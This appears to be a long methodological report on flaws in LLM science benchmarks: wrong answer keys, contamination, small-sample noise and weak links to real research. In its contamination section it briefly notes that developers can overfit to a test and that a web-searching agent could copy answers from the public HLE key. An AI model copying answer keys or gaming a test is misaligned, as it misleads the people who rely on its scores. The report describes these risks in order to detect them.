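*You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* recommends that builders publish the full setup, test the effect of removing important parts, and ideally give a range of scores over reasonable variations. For Claude Opus 4.7 on the 2025 chemistry olympiad, the two ways of presenting the questions alone would give a range of 31 to 42 points.

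## Wrong answer keys, leaked questions and other faulty items

If a question's answer key is wrong, the marking program rejects the right answer and may accept a wrong one, and no choice of prompt, tools or time limit can correct for this. Scores are also misleading when a question omits a fact that solvers need or has two defensible answers. If a question was in a model's training data, a correct answer may show only that the model remembers it.

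### Why small tasks suffer most

Suppose a chemistry suite has 1,000 questions, including 40 on interpreting spectra, and 20 of the 1,000 have a wrong key. Ten of those 20 are spectrum questions, perhaps because one author took them all from the same faulty source. A model can correctly answer 80% of the questions in every task, and its mistakes never match a wrong key. On spectra it can earn marks on only 30 questions and answers 24 of those correctly, so it scores 60%. On the other 960 questions it earns 760 marks, or 79.2%. Its overall score is 78.4%.

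The wrong keys lower the overall score by 1.6 points, which few readers would notice, and the spectrum score by 20. A chemist would conclude that the model is bad at spectra, although it is as good at them as at everything else. Wrong keys also make models look more alike. A second model that can solve 40% of the spectra would score 30%, so its gap with the first model would shrink from 40 points to 30.

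### Errors that pass from one test to the next

Gema and colleagues put the error rate of MMLU's answer labels at 6.49% in an audit cited by Paquin and Jain. If that rate holds for the whole test, about 910 of its 14,042 questions are faulty. The leading models levelled off at 86% to 87%, so faulty questions could have accounted for up to half of the marks they missed.

Experts checked MMLU-Pro's answers, but some wrong keys remained and passed into later tests. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) found such errors in tests of how well models judge other models' answers. One of these tests, JudgeBench, has 102 knowledge questions that take their correct answers from MMLU-Pro. JudgeBench's builders checked them with a program and a language model, and dropped any question on which the two disagreed. Land and Bikel's method still flagged probable errors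 in 14 of the 97 questions it could analyse.

Copying questions from one test to another can also multiply errors. Land and Bikel found that mistakes in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, reappeared in later tests, sometimes in many generated variants of the same problem.

### The audits of Humanity's Last Exam

Several groups have checked the answer keys of Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which has 2,500 questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists wrote the questions, and a $500,000 prize fund rewarded the best. A question reached human reviewers only if the leading models of the time had failed it. A wrong key helps a question pass this filter, or any other that selects questions models fail, because a model that answers correctly is marked wrong. The organisers did not expect reviewers to verify each solution in full, according to *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess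 AI capabilities* (2026), by HLE's maintainers (the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI) and contributors.

In July 2025 FutureHouse, a research organisation that builds AI tools for science, published an audit of the 321 text-only chemistry and biology questions in HLE. An AI agent searched the literature for evidence on each answer, and independent experts took part in the review. Ríos (2025), in *About accuracy in Humanity's Last Exam*, reports that peer-reviewed papers directly contradicted about 30% of the official answers and supported about 50%, while the remaining 20% depended on interpretation. The Decoder's *Nearly 29 percent of "Humanity's Last Exam" chemistry/biology answers are wrong* puts the contradicted share at 29% and calls those answers incorrect or misleading. FutureHouse also released a vetted subset of 149 questions.

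The maintainers responded with lower figures in their paper, published in *Nature* in January 2026. They had recruited students from top American universities to solve a sample of 200 questions in full. The organisers, students and question writers then discussed each suspected error until they agreed. After removing or revising questions with similar problems, the maintainers repeated the exercise on another 200 and estimated that experts disagreed with 15.4% of the public answers, or about 385 questions. For a subset on biology, chemistry and health, the rate was about 18%. It rose to 25%, close to FutureHouse's figure, if a single dissenting reviewer was enough to mark a question as faulty.

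The maintainers argue that one reviewer can easily miss an old paper or a basic concept that justifies an answer, and that some questions draw on contributors' own experiments, which a literature search may not find. These are fair objections to FutureHouse's method. But contributors who help decide whether their own questions are wrong have a reason to defend them, since an accepted question could earn a prize and co-authorship. The true error rate for biology and chemistry is probably between 18% and 30%, and even 18% is high for a test on which the best model in the paper, GPT-5, scored 25.3%.

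In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues at Alibaba (2026) checked all 2,500 questions. Outside experts judged each question, and several leading models tried it eight times each to show where they consistently disagreed with the key. Alibaba's own experts then decided whether the question was sound. If it was faulty but repairable, two outside teams independently proposed corrections and the Alibaba experts settled on a final version. The team kept 668 questions unchanged, revised 1,143 and listed 689 as uncertain.

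Many of the 1,143 revisions corrected only the worked solution, which does not affect scores, so the total does not mean that 46% of the keys were wrong. The models' scores before and after the corrections allow a rough estimate of how many revisions affected them. The table shows these scores, as percentages of correct answers, for five of the seven models in the results. The last two columns cover only questions whose wording or answer changed.

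| Model | All questions, before | All questions, after | Changed questions, before | Changed questions, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 40.4 | 48.2 | 19.0 | 48.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 39.0 | 46.8 | 20.0 | 50.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 33.4 | 43.3 | 14.4 | 52.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 30.0 | 38.8 | 14.2 | 48.2 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 24.9 | 36.4 | 7.9 | 47.5 |

GPT-5.2 gained 38 points on the changed questions and 10 points overall. If the whole gain came from the changed questions, they make up about a quarter of the test, and the other models' gains imply a similar share. The ranking of the five models on the whole test stayed the same, but on the changed questions alone GPT-5.2 moved from third to first. The faulty items would therefore have misled anyone who compared models on a small group of questions that contained many of them.

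The gains were largest in physics and in biology and medicine, and smaller in chemistry and computer science. Some of the models' apparent weakness in biology therefore came from errors in the answer key. The corrected keys may be biased towards the models' answers, because the experts saw those answers while they worked. Alibaba also makes the Qwen models, but Qwen3-Max gained 8.2 points overall, no more than its rivals, so there is no sign that the corrections favoured it.

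One of the corrections concerns an exciton, an electron bound to the positive gap it leaves in a crystal. In a very thin material, the binding energy at level n is R / (n − ½)², where R is a constant of the material. The binding energy at level 1 is 2 electronvolts, so R is 0.5 electronvolts and the binding energy at level 3 is 0.5 / 6.25, or 0.08 electronvolts. In the original solution, the binding energy was confused with two other energies. This gave a negative R, which makes no physical sense.

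*The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026), a study of reasoning in physics, examined 99 of HLE's physics questions and found that 16 had an incorrect or physically impossible answer. Others had more than one defensible answer. One question on metal fatigue requires a maximum number of loading cycles. The answer key uses ten million, but one million is equally standard, so a model that uses it is marked wrong even if its reasoning is correct. The 16% figure is approximate because it comes from only 99 questions, but it is close to the maintainers' estimate for the whole test.

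### Finding wrong keys from models' answers

Expert audits are slow, so Land and Bikel looked for a way to choose which questions to check first. Stronger models match the key more often than weaker ones on sound questions, but when the key is wrong, they tend to agree on the correct answer. They then match the key less often than weaker models, which scatter their guesses.

Land and Bikel, who work at the AI company Writer, published their method in May 2026. They collected the answers of 114 models to 20,986 questions from seven benchmarks. In four of the benchmarks, the model picks the best of several replies to a request. The others are GPQA Diamond and multiple-choice versions of the mathematics tests GSM8K and MATH. Before fitting, they removed 137 questions on which the most common answer was invalid or tied, and 1,685 on which every text-generating model gave the same answer, leaving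 19,164.

They then used a four-parameter item response model, which adds a lower and an upper limit to the two-parameter version:

P = c + (d − c) / (1 + e^(−a(θ − b)))

As before, θ is a model's ability, b is the question's difficulty and a is its discrimination. The lower limit c is the chance that a very weak model matches the key, and the upper limit d is the chance that an extremely strong model does. On a sound question, d should be close to 1 because a strong enough model will nearly always find the right answer.

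Estimating everything at once would involve about 80,000 unknown values, and a program can easily settle on a poor solution. Land and Bikel therefore estimated the models' abilities first. They used only the 16,300 questions on which models that were better overall did better, and set d to 1 for each of those questions. They then held the abilities fixed and examined each of the 19,164 questions separately.

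Ranking the questions by their estimated d works fairly well. However, most estimates are almost exactly 1 and 151 are almost exactly 0, so the questions within each group cannot be ranked by d. Some estimates are also misleading. One question with a wrong key had a d of 0.73, although stronger models clearly matched its key less often.

Land and Bikel solved this by fitting each question twice, once with d = 1 and once with d = 0. When d is 1, the curve rises from c towards 1 as ability increases. When d is 0, it falls from c towards 0. For each curve they calculated ℓ, the average logarithm of the probability that the curve assigns to what each model actually did. The score of the question is the difference:

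Δℓ = ℓ(d = 0) − ℓ(d = 1)

A positive score means that the falling curve fits better, so the key may be wrong.

For example, suppose five weak models and five strong ones answer a question, and three of the weak ones and none of the strong ones match the key. The best falling curve gives the weak models a probability of 0.6 and the strong ones a probability near 0, so ℓ is (3 ln 0.6 + 2 ln 0.4) / 10, or −0.34. A curve with d = 1 cannot fall, so the best one is flat at 0.3, the overall share of matches. Its ℓ is (3 ln 0.3 + 7 ln 0.7) / 10, or −0.61. Δℓ is therefore 0.27, a strong sign of a wrong key. A real question about business etiquette in Japan had a Δℓ of 0.158. The reply marked as better in its key claimed that Japanese women are expected to take the lead in business meetings.

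Of the 100 questions with the highest scores, 98% had a wrong key, as did 95% of the top 200. These figures leave out questions with no single best answer. Of the 874 questions with a positive score, 81% had either a wrong key or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the other questions. A much simpler rule, which ranks questions by how often the ten strongest models miss the key, was right for 91.5% of its top 200, so a builder could get most of the benefit without fitting any curves.

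### Why expert questions are harder to check this way

Land and Bikel could not have people check all 20,000 or so questions, so they used GPT-5.4 to decide which keys were wrong. It read arguments for the key from up to three strong models and arguments against it from up to three. The 95% therefore measures agreement with a strong model's judgement, while the method looks for questions on which strong models disagree with the key. Removing GPT-5.4 from the 114 models left the ranking almost unchanged, but this doesn't rule out mistakes that strong models share. When Land and Bikel reviewed the top suspects themselves, they found that GPT-5.4 sometimes chose the key when neither answer was clearly better.

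They also treated every GPQA Diamond key as correct, because only specialists can judge those questions. Six of the 165 questions in the analysis had a positive score, and all six counted as false alarms. One is about which of four molecules has a certain threefold symmetry, and the stronger models tended to choose the same alternative over the key's answer. A wrong key can produce this pattern, but so can a tempting wrong option, which GPQA includes on purpose. Specialists could check the six questions quite quickly, but until someone does, the 95% is evidence about everyday requests and school mathematics, and little evidence of how well the method finds errors in expert science.

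The method also gives little information when nearly all models miss a question. If no model's answer matches the key, a falling curve that starts at 0 fits perfectly, and so does a rising curve whose difficulty is beyond every model. Both values of ℓ are then close to 0, and so is Δℓ, whether the question is wrong or only very hard. Land and Bikel dropped 27 such questions before the fit and inspected them by hand. This group would be much larger in HLE, where question writers needed questions that models couldn't answer.

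Detection also gets worse with fewer models. When Land and Bikel reduced their 114 models to 29, the share of correct detections in the top 100 fell from 98% to 90%. With seven models it was 71%, slightly worse than the simple rule's 75%. The Stanford AIMS Lab has published question-by-question results on HLE for 19 models, but they cover only 39% of the model-question pairs, or about seven models per question. For a test like this, it may be more useful to look at the answers marked wrong. If strong models give many different answers, the question is probably just hard, but if they all give the same one, an expert should check the key. Models can also share a mistake, as they may have done on SDE's questions about porous crystals.

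### How questions leak

Contamination is a model's exposure to test questions or answers before or during the test. It often happens by accident because developers train on large amounts of public text, which can include published benchmarks. Bean and colleagues point out that developers can overfit a popular test without training on any of its questions. If they repeatedly keep the training methods that raise their models' scores on it, the models become better suited to that test than to the work it represents.

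Wrong answer keys can help detect contamination, because a model that works out its own answers is less likely to agree with them than one that saw them in training. Land and Bikel's 114 models included six reward models, which score other models' answers and help to train them. Skywork-Reward V2 Llama 8B agreed with 78% of the suspect keys on questions about which reply is better, compared with 38% for its peers. Its developers trained it on 40 million pairs of replies from public collections, which may have included some of the test questions. It may also have learned the same habits as the people and programs that made the keys, or its developers may have tuned it to these tests. They have not released its training data, so the result justifies further investigation but does not prove contamination.

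HLE's maintainers separate models released after the questions became public in their results table, because the developers of those models could have seen the questions. OpenAI's o1, released before the questions, scored 8.0%, and GPT-5, released after them, scored 25.3%. Much of the rise is surely real progress, but the two scores alone are not enough to determine how much.

When one benchmark reuses another's questions, those questions can enter training data from more sources. More than half of MMLU-Pro's questions come from MMLU, so a developer who removes MMLU from its training data may still train on some of the same questions through MMLU-Pro.

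Agents with web access can also find answers during the test. HLE's public files contain the answer and a worked solution for every question, so an agent could search for a question and copy the answer. Many scientific tasks legitimately involve finding research papers, but the final score doesn't show whether the agent read a paper or the answer key. Builders can check by reading the agent's search log.

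HLE's maintainers tested whether ordinary searches gave away the answers. They identified questions that models answered correctly with search and incorrectly without it, audited them by hand and removed those whose answers were easy to find. The removals hardly changed scores. The search models they used, such as GPT-4o search, are much weaker than today's agents, which might find more. In SEE, though, web search and code barely changed GPT-6 Astra's score, so it is very unlikely to have looked up the answer key on a large scale.

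### What the defences cost

The most common defence is to keep some questions private. FutureHouse released 80% of LAB-Bench and withheld 20% to check for contamination, and Scale AI keeps a private set of HLE questions to measure overfitting to the public ones. If a model does much better on the public questions than on equally hard private ones, its public score is suspect. Users can make this comparison only if the maintainers publish both scores. LAB-Bench's roughly 500 private questions are enough to reveal a large gap over the whole suite, but not on a small task. Private questions also become less private with use, because testing a closed model usually means sending them to its developer's servers.

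Wrong answer keys are harder to find when a test is private. FutureHouse, Zhai and colleagues and the physicists could audit HLE only because its questions and answers were public. Errors in a fully private test can survive for years unless the builder pays outsiders to review it in confidence. A mostly public test with a smaller private part seems the best compromise, if outside experts also check the private part.

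For data-analysis tasks, builders can publish the problem and withhold only the data used for marking, as STEMBench does. This works well against memorised answers, but other researchers cannot reproduce a score without the builder's help, and the approach doesn't suit questions with a short factual answer.

Running a test offline stops an agent from looking up answers, but it does not help when the questions were already in the training data. Offline testing also rules out some of the work that scientists want to measure. At least 495 of LABBench2's 1,912 items, about a quarter, require the model to find a paper, patent, clinical trial or database record. For these, a builder could allow web access but block the pages that contain the benchmark. SciPredict reduced the training-data problem by using only recent experiments, but this protection weakens as newer models are trained on data that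 may include the papers.

Bean and colleagues also recommend that builders put a canary string, a unique sequence of characters, in their files so that developers can find the files and remove them from training data. The string doesn't restrict access to the questions, but it works only if developers look for it and anyone who copies the questions copies the string too.

Builders can also replace the questions regularly. Models did significantly worse on new questions similar to GSM8K's, probably because of contamination, according to Bean and colleagues, although the new questions could also have been somewhat harder. A program can write new versions of some problems, and this would suit LABBench2's DNA sequence tasks because verifier functions can check any correct answer. But if the original problem has a wrong key, every new version may have the same error, as happened with GSM8K. Writing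 new expert questions requires new experts, so replacing them often is expensive.

HLE's maintainers plan a version called HLE-Rolling, which they will update with corrections and new questions. Edison Labs' *Benchmarks* page lists another curated subset, HLE Gold, as coming soon. Each new version makes older scores harder to compare. The same model, GPT-5.2, scored ten points higher on the version that Zhai and colleagues corrected than on the original HLE, so anyone publishing a score should name the version of the test as well as the model.

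## Telling a task-level failure from sampling noise

Even a suite with correct answer keys and no leaked questions can mislead, because each task score comes from a small sample of the questions its builders could have asked. A different set of equally good questions would give a somewhat different score. This difference tends to be larger when a task has fewer questions, so a low score on a small task may be due to chance alone.

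### The cost of splitting a score

Suppose a model answers a share p of n questions correctly and the questions are an independent random sample. The standard error is the typical distance between this score and the one the model would get on an unlimited supply of similar questions:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the score. A model that gets half of SDE's 1,125 questions right has an interval of ±3 points. SDE's scenario on making metal-organic frameworks has only 22 questions. A model that gets 11 right has a standard error of √(0.25 / 22), or 0.107, and an interval of ±21 points, so its true score could be from 29% to 71%. SDE's scenarios range from 5 to 140 questions, and more than half have 20 or fewer.

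The standard error formula fails for perfect scores. DeepSeek-R1 answered all 20 of SDE's questions on Lipinski's rule correctly, which gives a standard error of zero, as if the result were certain. The Wilson interval avoids this problem. Its lower limit for a perfect score on n questions is n / (n + 1.96²), or 84% for 20 questions. *evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) describes a software package that includes this interval among its standard methods.

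Song and colleagues call a difference between two models significant if their scores in a scenario are more than 0.075 apart. By this measure, GPT-5 did significantly worse than o3, an earlier OpenAI model, in eight of the 43 scenarios. But an average scenario has about 26 questions, so a gap of 0.075 is about two questions. Suppose two equally good models each have a 60% chance of answering a question correctly, and their results have a correlation of 0.5. The first will trail the second by at least two questions out of 26 about 27% of the time, or in roughly 12 of 43 scenarios. The eight scenarios are therefore no evidence that GPT-5 is worse than o3 at any of these tasks.

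A conventional test at the 5% level is stricter, but 43 such tests would still produce about two false alarms on average. If the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 89%.

GPT-5 scored 0.85 on retrosynthesis and 0.23 on NMR structures. With 48 and 31 questions, the standard error of the difference is about 0.09, so the gap of 0.62 is nearly seven standard errors. Song and colleagues give partial credit for structures that resemble the right one, which can only make the true standard error smaller than this estimate. The gap isn't sampling noise, though it may reflect harder NMR questions.

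### Questions that share a template

The formula also assumes that every question gives independent information. A model that cannot design primers for one gene will probably fail on the next gene too, so a second question of this kind adds little. Statisticians allow for this with the design effect:

D = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here m is the number of questions in each cluster, or group of related questions, and ρ is the correlation between results on two questions from the same cluster. Dividing the total number of questions by D gives the number of independent questions that would carry the same information.

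LABBench2's 400 sequence questions come from 20 templates with 20 variants each. If ρ is 0.5, D is 10.5, so the 400 questions carry about as much information as 38 independent ones, and the interval around a score of 50% widens from ±5 points to ±16. The value of 0.5 is an assumption, and a ρ of 0.1 would make the 400 questions equivalent to 138 independent ones. But Laurent and colleagues found very uneven scores across the templates, which suggests that ρ is well above zero.

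Readers need this correction if they want to draw conclusions about sequence work in general, but not if they care only about these 20 kinds of problem, because the templates then aren't a sample from a larger set. Either way, the score on any one template comes from 20 questions and has an interval of up to ±22 points.

Clusters can also undermine a comparison between models. In *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, Kotawala (2026) examined the ten models with the best MMLU-Pro scores on a public leaderboard. The fourth and fifth were 6.6 points apart, a gap that 432 questions would be enough to detect reliably if all questions were independent. But the lead came mainly from certain subjects. Treating the 14 subjects as clusters, Kotawala estimated that 13,621 questions were needed, more than the 12,032 in the test. A different mix of subjects could therefore have shrunk the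 lead considerably.

With only 14 clusters, such estimates are rough. Four of the nine gaps between neighbouring models were too small for the test to detect reliably if the questions were treated as independent, and six if they were clustered by subject. Other ways of grouping related questions gave between five and nine such gaps.

### When the leader changes from field to field

*TruthInsightBench* (Zhibo Yang, Chen Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether AI agents can make well-supported discoveries from scientific data. Its 40 tasks come from 40 published studies in ten fields, with three to five tasks per field. The agent receives a neutral goal and the data, but not the study's conclusions. A language model scores the agent's claims on 29 criteria, such as whether the agent ruled out simpler explanations.

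The researchers compared four coding agents (Claude Code, Codex CLI, OpenScience and DeepSeek Harness), all running the same DeepSeek model, and ran each agent once per task. Average scores ranged from 58.4 to 60.3 out of 100. They calculated a p-value for each pair of agents, which is the probability of a difference at least as large as the one observed if the two were equally good. The smallest was 0.118, above the usual threshold of 0.05.

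Each agent led in two or three of the ten fields, but Yang, Zhang and colleagues rightly do not claim that the agents specialise in particular fields. In seven of the ten, the leader was ahead of the runner-up by at most 1.1 points, while an agent's scores on different tasks typically varied by five to seven points around its average.

They do consider one lead clear, Claude Code's 7.72 points in materials science, but even this is doubtful. Their results imply that the difference between two agents on a single task can have a standard deviation of about seven points, so an average over four tasks would have a standard error of about 3.6 points. The lead would then be about two standard errors, but with only four tasks it would have to exceed about three to pass a 5% test. It is also the largest lead in ten fields, and the largest of ten differences is often large even when all of them are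 due to chance.

The same study found much larger gaps between kinds of work. Every agent earned 78% to 81% of the points for evidence that a reader can trace from the data to the claim, but only 11% to 16% of the points for testing its explanation against controls. These figures pool 724 claims, and the gap is about the same for all four agents, so it can't be sampling noise. The grader could still account for part of the gap, since Yang, Zhang and colleagues have not yet checked its marks against experts'. All four agents also used the same model, so other models may not share the weakness.

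### Comparing models on the same questions

Comparing two models question by question on the same test removes much of the noise, because both face the same easy and hard questions. McNemar's test does this for right-or-wrong answers by counting only the questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. If the models are equally good, each of these questions is equally likely to favour either one. The p-value is the probability, under that assumption, of a split at least as uneven as the observed one.

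In the two invented cases below, model A gets 17 of 26 questions right and model B gets 11.

| | Only A right | Only B right | Both right | Both wrong | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case 1 | 6 | 0 | 11 | 9 | 0.03 |
| Case 2 | 9 | 3 | 8 | 6 | 0.15 |

The totals are identical, but only case 1 is good evidence that A is better. Six to nil is also the smallest lead that can pass the test at the 5% level, because five to nil gives a p-value of 0.06. A two-question lead can therefore never be significant in a single run, and on 26 questions the smallest significant gap is 23 percentage points. SDE's scenario on infrared spectra has only five questions, so it cannot show a significant difference between any two models.

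Kotawala compared five small open models in pairs on four existing tests. The paired method typically needed fewer than half as many questions as a method that ignored the pairing. However, it requires each model's result on every question, and many developers publish only totals. Chandrahas had only totals for nine models on MMLU's 14,042 questions and found that three of the eight gaps between models ranked next to each other were not significant, including GPT-4o's 0.8-point deficit to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. A paired test might have found some of these three gaps significant.

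### Running the test more than once

A model can answer the same question correctly on one attempt and incorrectly on the next. Repeated runs reduce this noise, but not the noise from the choice of questions. If each of n questions gets k attempts, then

SE = √((σ_q² + σ_a² / k) / n)

where σ_q² is the variation in success rates between questions and σ_a² is the variation between attempts at the same question. Together they add up to p(1 − p).

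Suppose a model scores 50% on a task with 26 questions, and half of the variation comes from which questions were sampled and half from randomness in the model's answers. The 95% interval is ±19 points with one run and ±15 with five, and more runs cannot narrow it below about ±14. Treating the five runs as 130 separate questions would wrongly give ±9.

LifeSciBench has only nine items on communicating science. More attempts would give a more precise estimate of a model's performance on these nine but little information about how the model would do on another nine.

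Builders can also make a model's answers less random by lowering a setting called temperature. Mandujano Reyes (2026), in *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation*, advises against doing this to reduce noise, because the test should use the same temperature users will have.

### Correcting for many comparisons

Every additional comparison adds another chance of a false alarm. Mandujano Reyes simulated four equally good models taking the same 400 questions and compared all six pairs. At least one pair looked significantly different in 19% of the simulations.

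The simplest remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the 5% threshold by the number of comparisons. It lowered the false-alarm rate in the simulation to 4%. In real results from six open models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, five of the 15 model pairs differed significantly before the correction and three after it.

For SDE's 43 scenarios, the corrected significance threshold is 0.05 / 43, or about 0.0012. To reach it with McNemar's test on 26 questions, one model must correctly answer at least eleven questions that the other gets wrong, even if the reverse never happens. That is a gap of 42 percentage points, so many real weaknesses would be too small to detect.

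Two other methods can detect more real differences than Bonferroni. Holm's method compares the smallest p-value with 0.05 / 43, the next with 0.05 / 42 and so on, and stops at the first one that exceeds its threshold. It protects against false alarms as well as Bonferroni does and never finds fewer differences. The Benjamini–Hochberg method instead limits the expected share of false alarms among the differences it reports. The analyst sorts the p-values from smallest to largest, finds the last one that is no greater than 0.05 × (its rank) / 43, and reports that one and all those before it. This suits a developer who wants a list of possible weaknesses to investigate, while Holm's method is better for a public claim that a model fails at a particular task.

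Whichever method they use, analysts have to count every comparison they made, including unpublished ones. Someone who looks at 43 scenarios and reports only the most striking one still has to count all 43.

### Borrowing strength from other fields

A model's results on other tasks also help estimate its ability on a small one, because abilities in different fields are strongly correlated. *LLM Benchmarking via Representation Multi-task Learning* uses this correlation in a multi-domain version of item response theory, which applies the two-parameter formula with a separate ability for each field. The fitting procedure looks for values that match the answers well, but adds a penalty, multiplied by a number λ, for each field whose ranking of models departs from the general one. Each field is fitted separately when λ is zero, and all fields get the same ranking when λ is extremely large. The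 researchers choose λ by cross-validation, fitting the values to part of the data and checking how well they predict the rest.

In simulations with 100 models and 18 fields of 50 to 100 questions each, this compromise estimated the models' abilities in each field much more accurately than separate estimates for each field did. When the fields differed substantially, it was also much more accurate than a single shared ranking.

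The researchers then applied the method to the answers of 4,272 open models on 56 MMLU subjects. Borrowing made sense for most subjects, but the ranking of models for college mathematics correlated at only 0.44 with the general ranking. A method that forced all subjects to share one ranking would have misjudged many models in that subject. It also distorted the overall ranking, in which 271 models fell by more than 1,000 places.

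Borrowing can hide exactly the kind of failure that a domain suite is meant to find. A simple version of it takes a weighted average of the score on a task and the score that the other tasks predict. The weight on the task's own score is

w = τ² / (τ² + SE²)

where τ is the typical gap between a model's true score on a task and the prediction. GPT-5 scored 23% on SDE's 31 NMR questions, with a standard error of 7.6 points, and about 60% in chemistry overall. If τ is 10 points, w is 0.63 and the estimate for NMR rises to about 36%. If τ is 25 points, w is 0.92 and the estimate is 26%. The wide spread of GPT-5's scores across SDE's scenarios makes the larger value more plausible, but an analyst who assumed that tasks are similar would have made a severe weakness look moderate.

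*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (2025) limits this risk by sharing information only between related parts of the same field. Estimating τ, or λ, also requires results from enough tasks or models, which a new suite may not have. It is safest to publish the raw task scores alongside the adjusted ones.

### How many questions a claim needs

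Bean and colleagues found that only 16.0% of the 445 benchmarks they reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), a study by Messing found that typical evaluations report standard errors 40% to 60% too small.

Builders can avoid much of this trouble by deciding what they want to claim before they write the questions. For a gap δ between two models that answer the same questions, the number needed is

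n = (1.96 + 0.84)² σ² / δ²

where σ² is the variance of the difference between the two models' results on a question. The 1.96 sets the 5% test, and the 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap that is really there. If the models' scores are p and q and their results have a correlation r, then σ² = p(1 − p) + q(1 − q) − 2r√(p(1 − p)q(1 − q)).

Kotawala warns that it is easy to underestimate the number of questions needed for a paired comparison when using standard calculators. Several of them give the number of questions per model for two separate groups, and multiplying that number by (1 − r), where r is the correlation, gives only about half the questions needed. To tell 65% from 60% with a correlation of 0.3, a builder needs 1,028 questions, but this shortcut gives 515.

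The table assumes scores near 50%, a correlation of 0.5 and independent questions. The last column applies the Bonferroni correction for a suite of 43 tasks.

| Claim about a task | Questions needed, one task | Questions needed per task, 43 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| A model's score is accurate to ±10 points | 100 | 265 |
| A model's score is accurate to ±5 points | 385 | 1,055 |
| One model is 20 points better than another | 50 | 100 |
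| One model is 10 points better than another | 195 | 415 |
| One model is 5 points better than another | 785 | 1,670 |

Detecting a severe failure takes far fewer questions. If a model gets 5 of 20 right, the Wilson interval runs from 11% to 47%, which is enough to conclude that it fails more than half the time. Twenty questions per task would also usually reveal a gap as wide as GPT-5's between retrosynthesis and NMR. But ranking leading models that are a few points apart takes hundreds of questions per task, and few domain suites have that many.

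When questions share templates, the builder has to multiply these numbers by the design effect, so a new template adds much more information than a new variant of an existing one. With ρ at 0.5, 100 questions are equivalent to about 67 independent questions if they come from 50 templates, but only about ten if they come from five.

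## Whether suite scores predict performance in real research

A suite with enough questions can measure quite precisely how well a model answers questions of that kind. But the suite's scores may not predict how well the model will do research in a laboratory that adopts it, even when the answer keys are sound and the margins of error are small.

### Comparing scores with an outside result

To test a suite's predictive validity, researchers score several models on it. They then have the same models work on tasks outside the suite and measure the results by an independent standard, such as whether a synthesis produced the intended compound. If the suite has predictive validity, models with higher scores tend to get better results. Universities check entrance examinations similarly, by comparing students' marks with their later grades.

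Detecting such a link takes more models than most studies include. If the true correlation between scores and results is r, the number of models needed for an 80% chance of detecting it at the 5% level is roughly

n = 3 + ((1.96 + 0.84) / artanh r)²

where artanh is the inverse hyperbolic tangent. This gives 10 models for a correlation of 0.8, 20 for 0.6 and 47 for 0.4. Four models are far too few, since scores and results with no connection at all would still put four models in the same order one time in 24.

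Researchers can also test whether a single model does better on projects whose component questions it answers well. This is more useful to a scientist who already has a model and wants to know what to use it for.

In Bean and colleagues' review of 445 benchmarks, only 31.2% included a comparison with a more realistic setting. Even when a benchmark's problems are close to real research, as STEMBench's are, its scores alone don't show how well a model would do research.

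### SDE's eight projects

Song and colleagues built SDE to compare question scores with project results. They set up eight research projects and matched each with the three most relevant question scenarios. In most projects, a model proposes candidates, such as molecules or equations, and a program scores them. The best candidates go back into the prompt, and the model tries to improve them in the next round.

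The table shows results for two of the models, with the best conventional method where the detailed results include one.

| Project | Measure | GPT-5 | DeepSeek-R1 | Conventional method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Planning multi-step syntheses | Targets solved, out of 100 | 53 | 42 | 83 |
| Designing drug-like molecules | Search score for one protein target, 0 to 1 | 0.695 | 0.749 | 0.794 |
| Designing metal complexes | Runs that found the best complex, out of 5 | 5 | 5 | – |
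| Designing crystals | Share that were stable, distinct and new | 55.3% | 48.3% | 3.3% |
| Designing proteins | Best result, averaged over five tasks, 0 to 1 | 0.856 | 0.871 | 0.751 |
| Finding genes that affect an immune signal | Genes found in five rounds | 83 | 74 | – |
| Finding equations that fit data | Problems with every prediction within 10% | 55.2% | 58.6% | 13.8% |
| Finding the lowest energy of 12 magnetic spins | Energy reached (lower is better) | −13.16 | −19.98 | −19.98 |

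In several projects, the models' performance was consistent with their scores on related questions. The leading models did well on questions about algebra, molecular properties and where proteins end up in a cell, and they also did well at finding equations and designing proteins. They did badly on questions about condensed matter and quantum information, and most of them also failed to find the best arrangement of 12 spins. Each spin points up or down, so there are only 4,096 arrangements, but GPT-5 missed the best one, which DeepSeek-R1 and a standard search method both found.

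This agreement is weaker evidence than it seems. Song and colleagues judged it project by project and did not calculate a correlation across the eight projects. Some of the matches are also loose. For instance, one of the three scenarios paired with protein design is about delivering gene-editing tools into cells.

Two projects clearly went against the pattern. The first involved transition metal complexes, in which molecules or ions called ligands surround a metal atom. No model did well on questions about the properties of these complexes, such as the charge state of the metal. In the project, the models had to choose ligands for a palladium atom so that an electric field would distort the complex's electrons as easily as possible. They saw 20 of the 1.37 million possible complexes and proposed ten more in each round. GPT-5, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 each found the best complex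 within 100 proposals from all five sets of starting examples. A hundred random picks would have had about one chance in 13,700 of including it. GPT-5-chat, a version of GPT-5 that doesn't reason at length, never found it.

The second exception was synthesis planning, where the leading models did well on questions about single reactions and poorly on complete routes. GPT-5 scored 0.85 on the retrosynthesis questions, but only 29% of the steps it proposed in the project were valid. For the questions, it had to choose from a list a sensible way to break up a molecule. In the project, it had to write out every molecule correctly, use reactions that were in a database and end with chemicals that a laboratory could buy.

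The older GPT-4o solved 60 of the 100 targets, more than any newer model. Song and colleagues ran each model only once, and GPT-4o's seven-point lead over GPT-5 is about one standard error, so it could easily be luck. The 30-point gap between GPT-5 and the best conventional method is too large to be luck.

The leading model also changed from project to project, and even within a single project. GPT-5 had the lowest search score of the five language models on the protein target in the table, but it produced the best final molecules on another objective, based on the diabetes drug sitagliptin.

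### Whether a project fails at its weakest step

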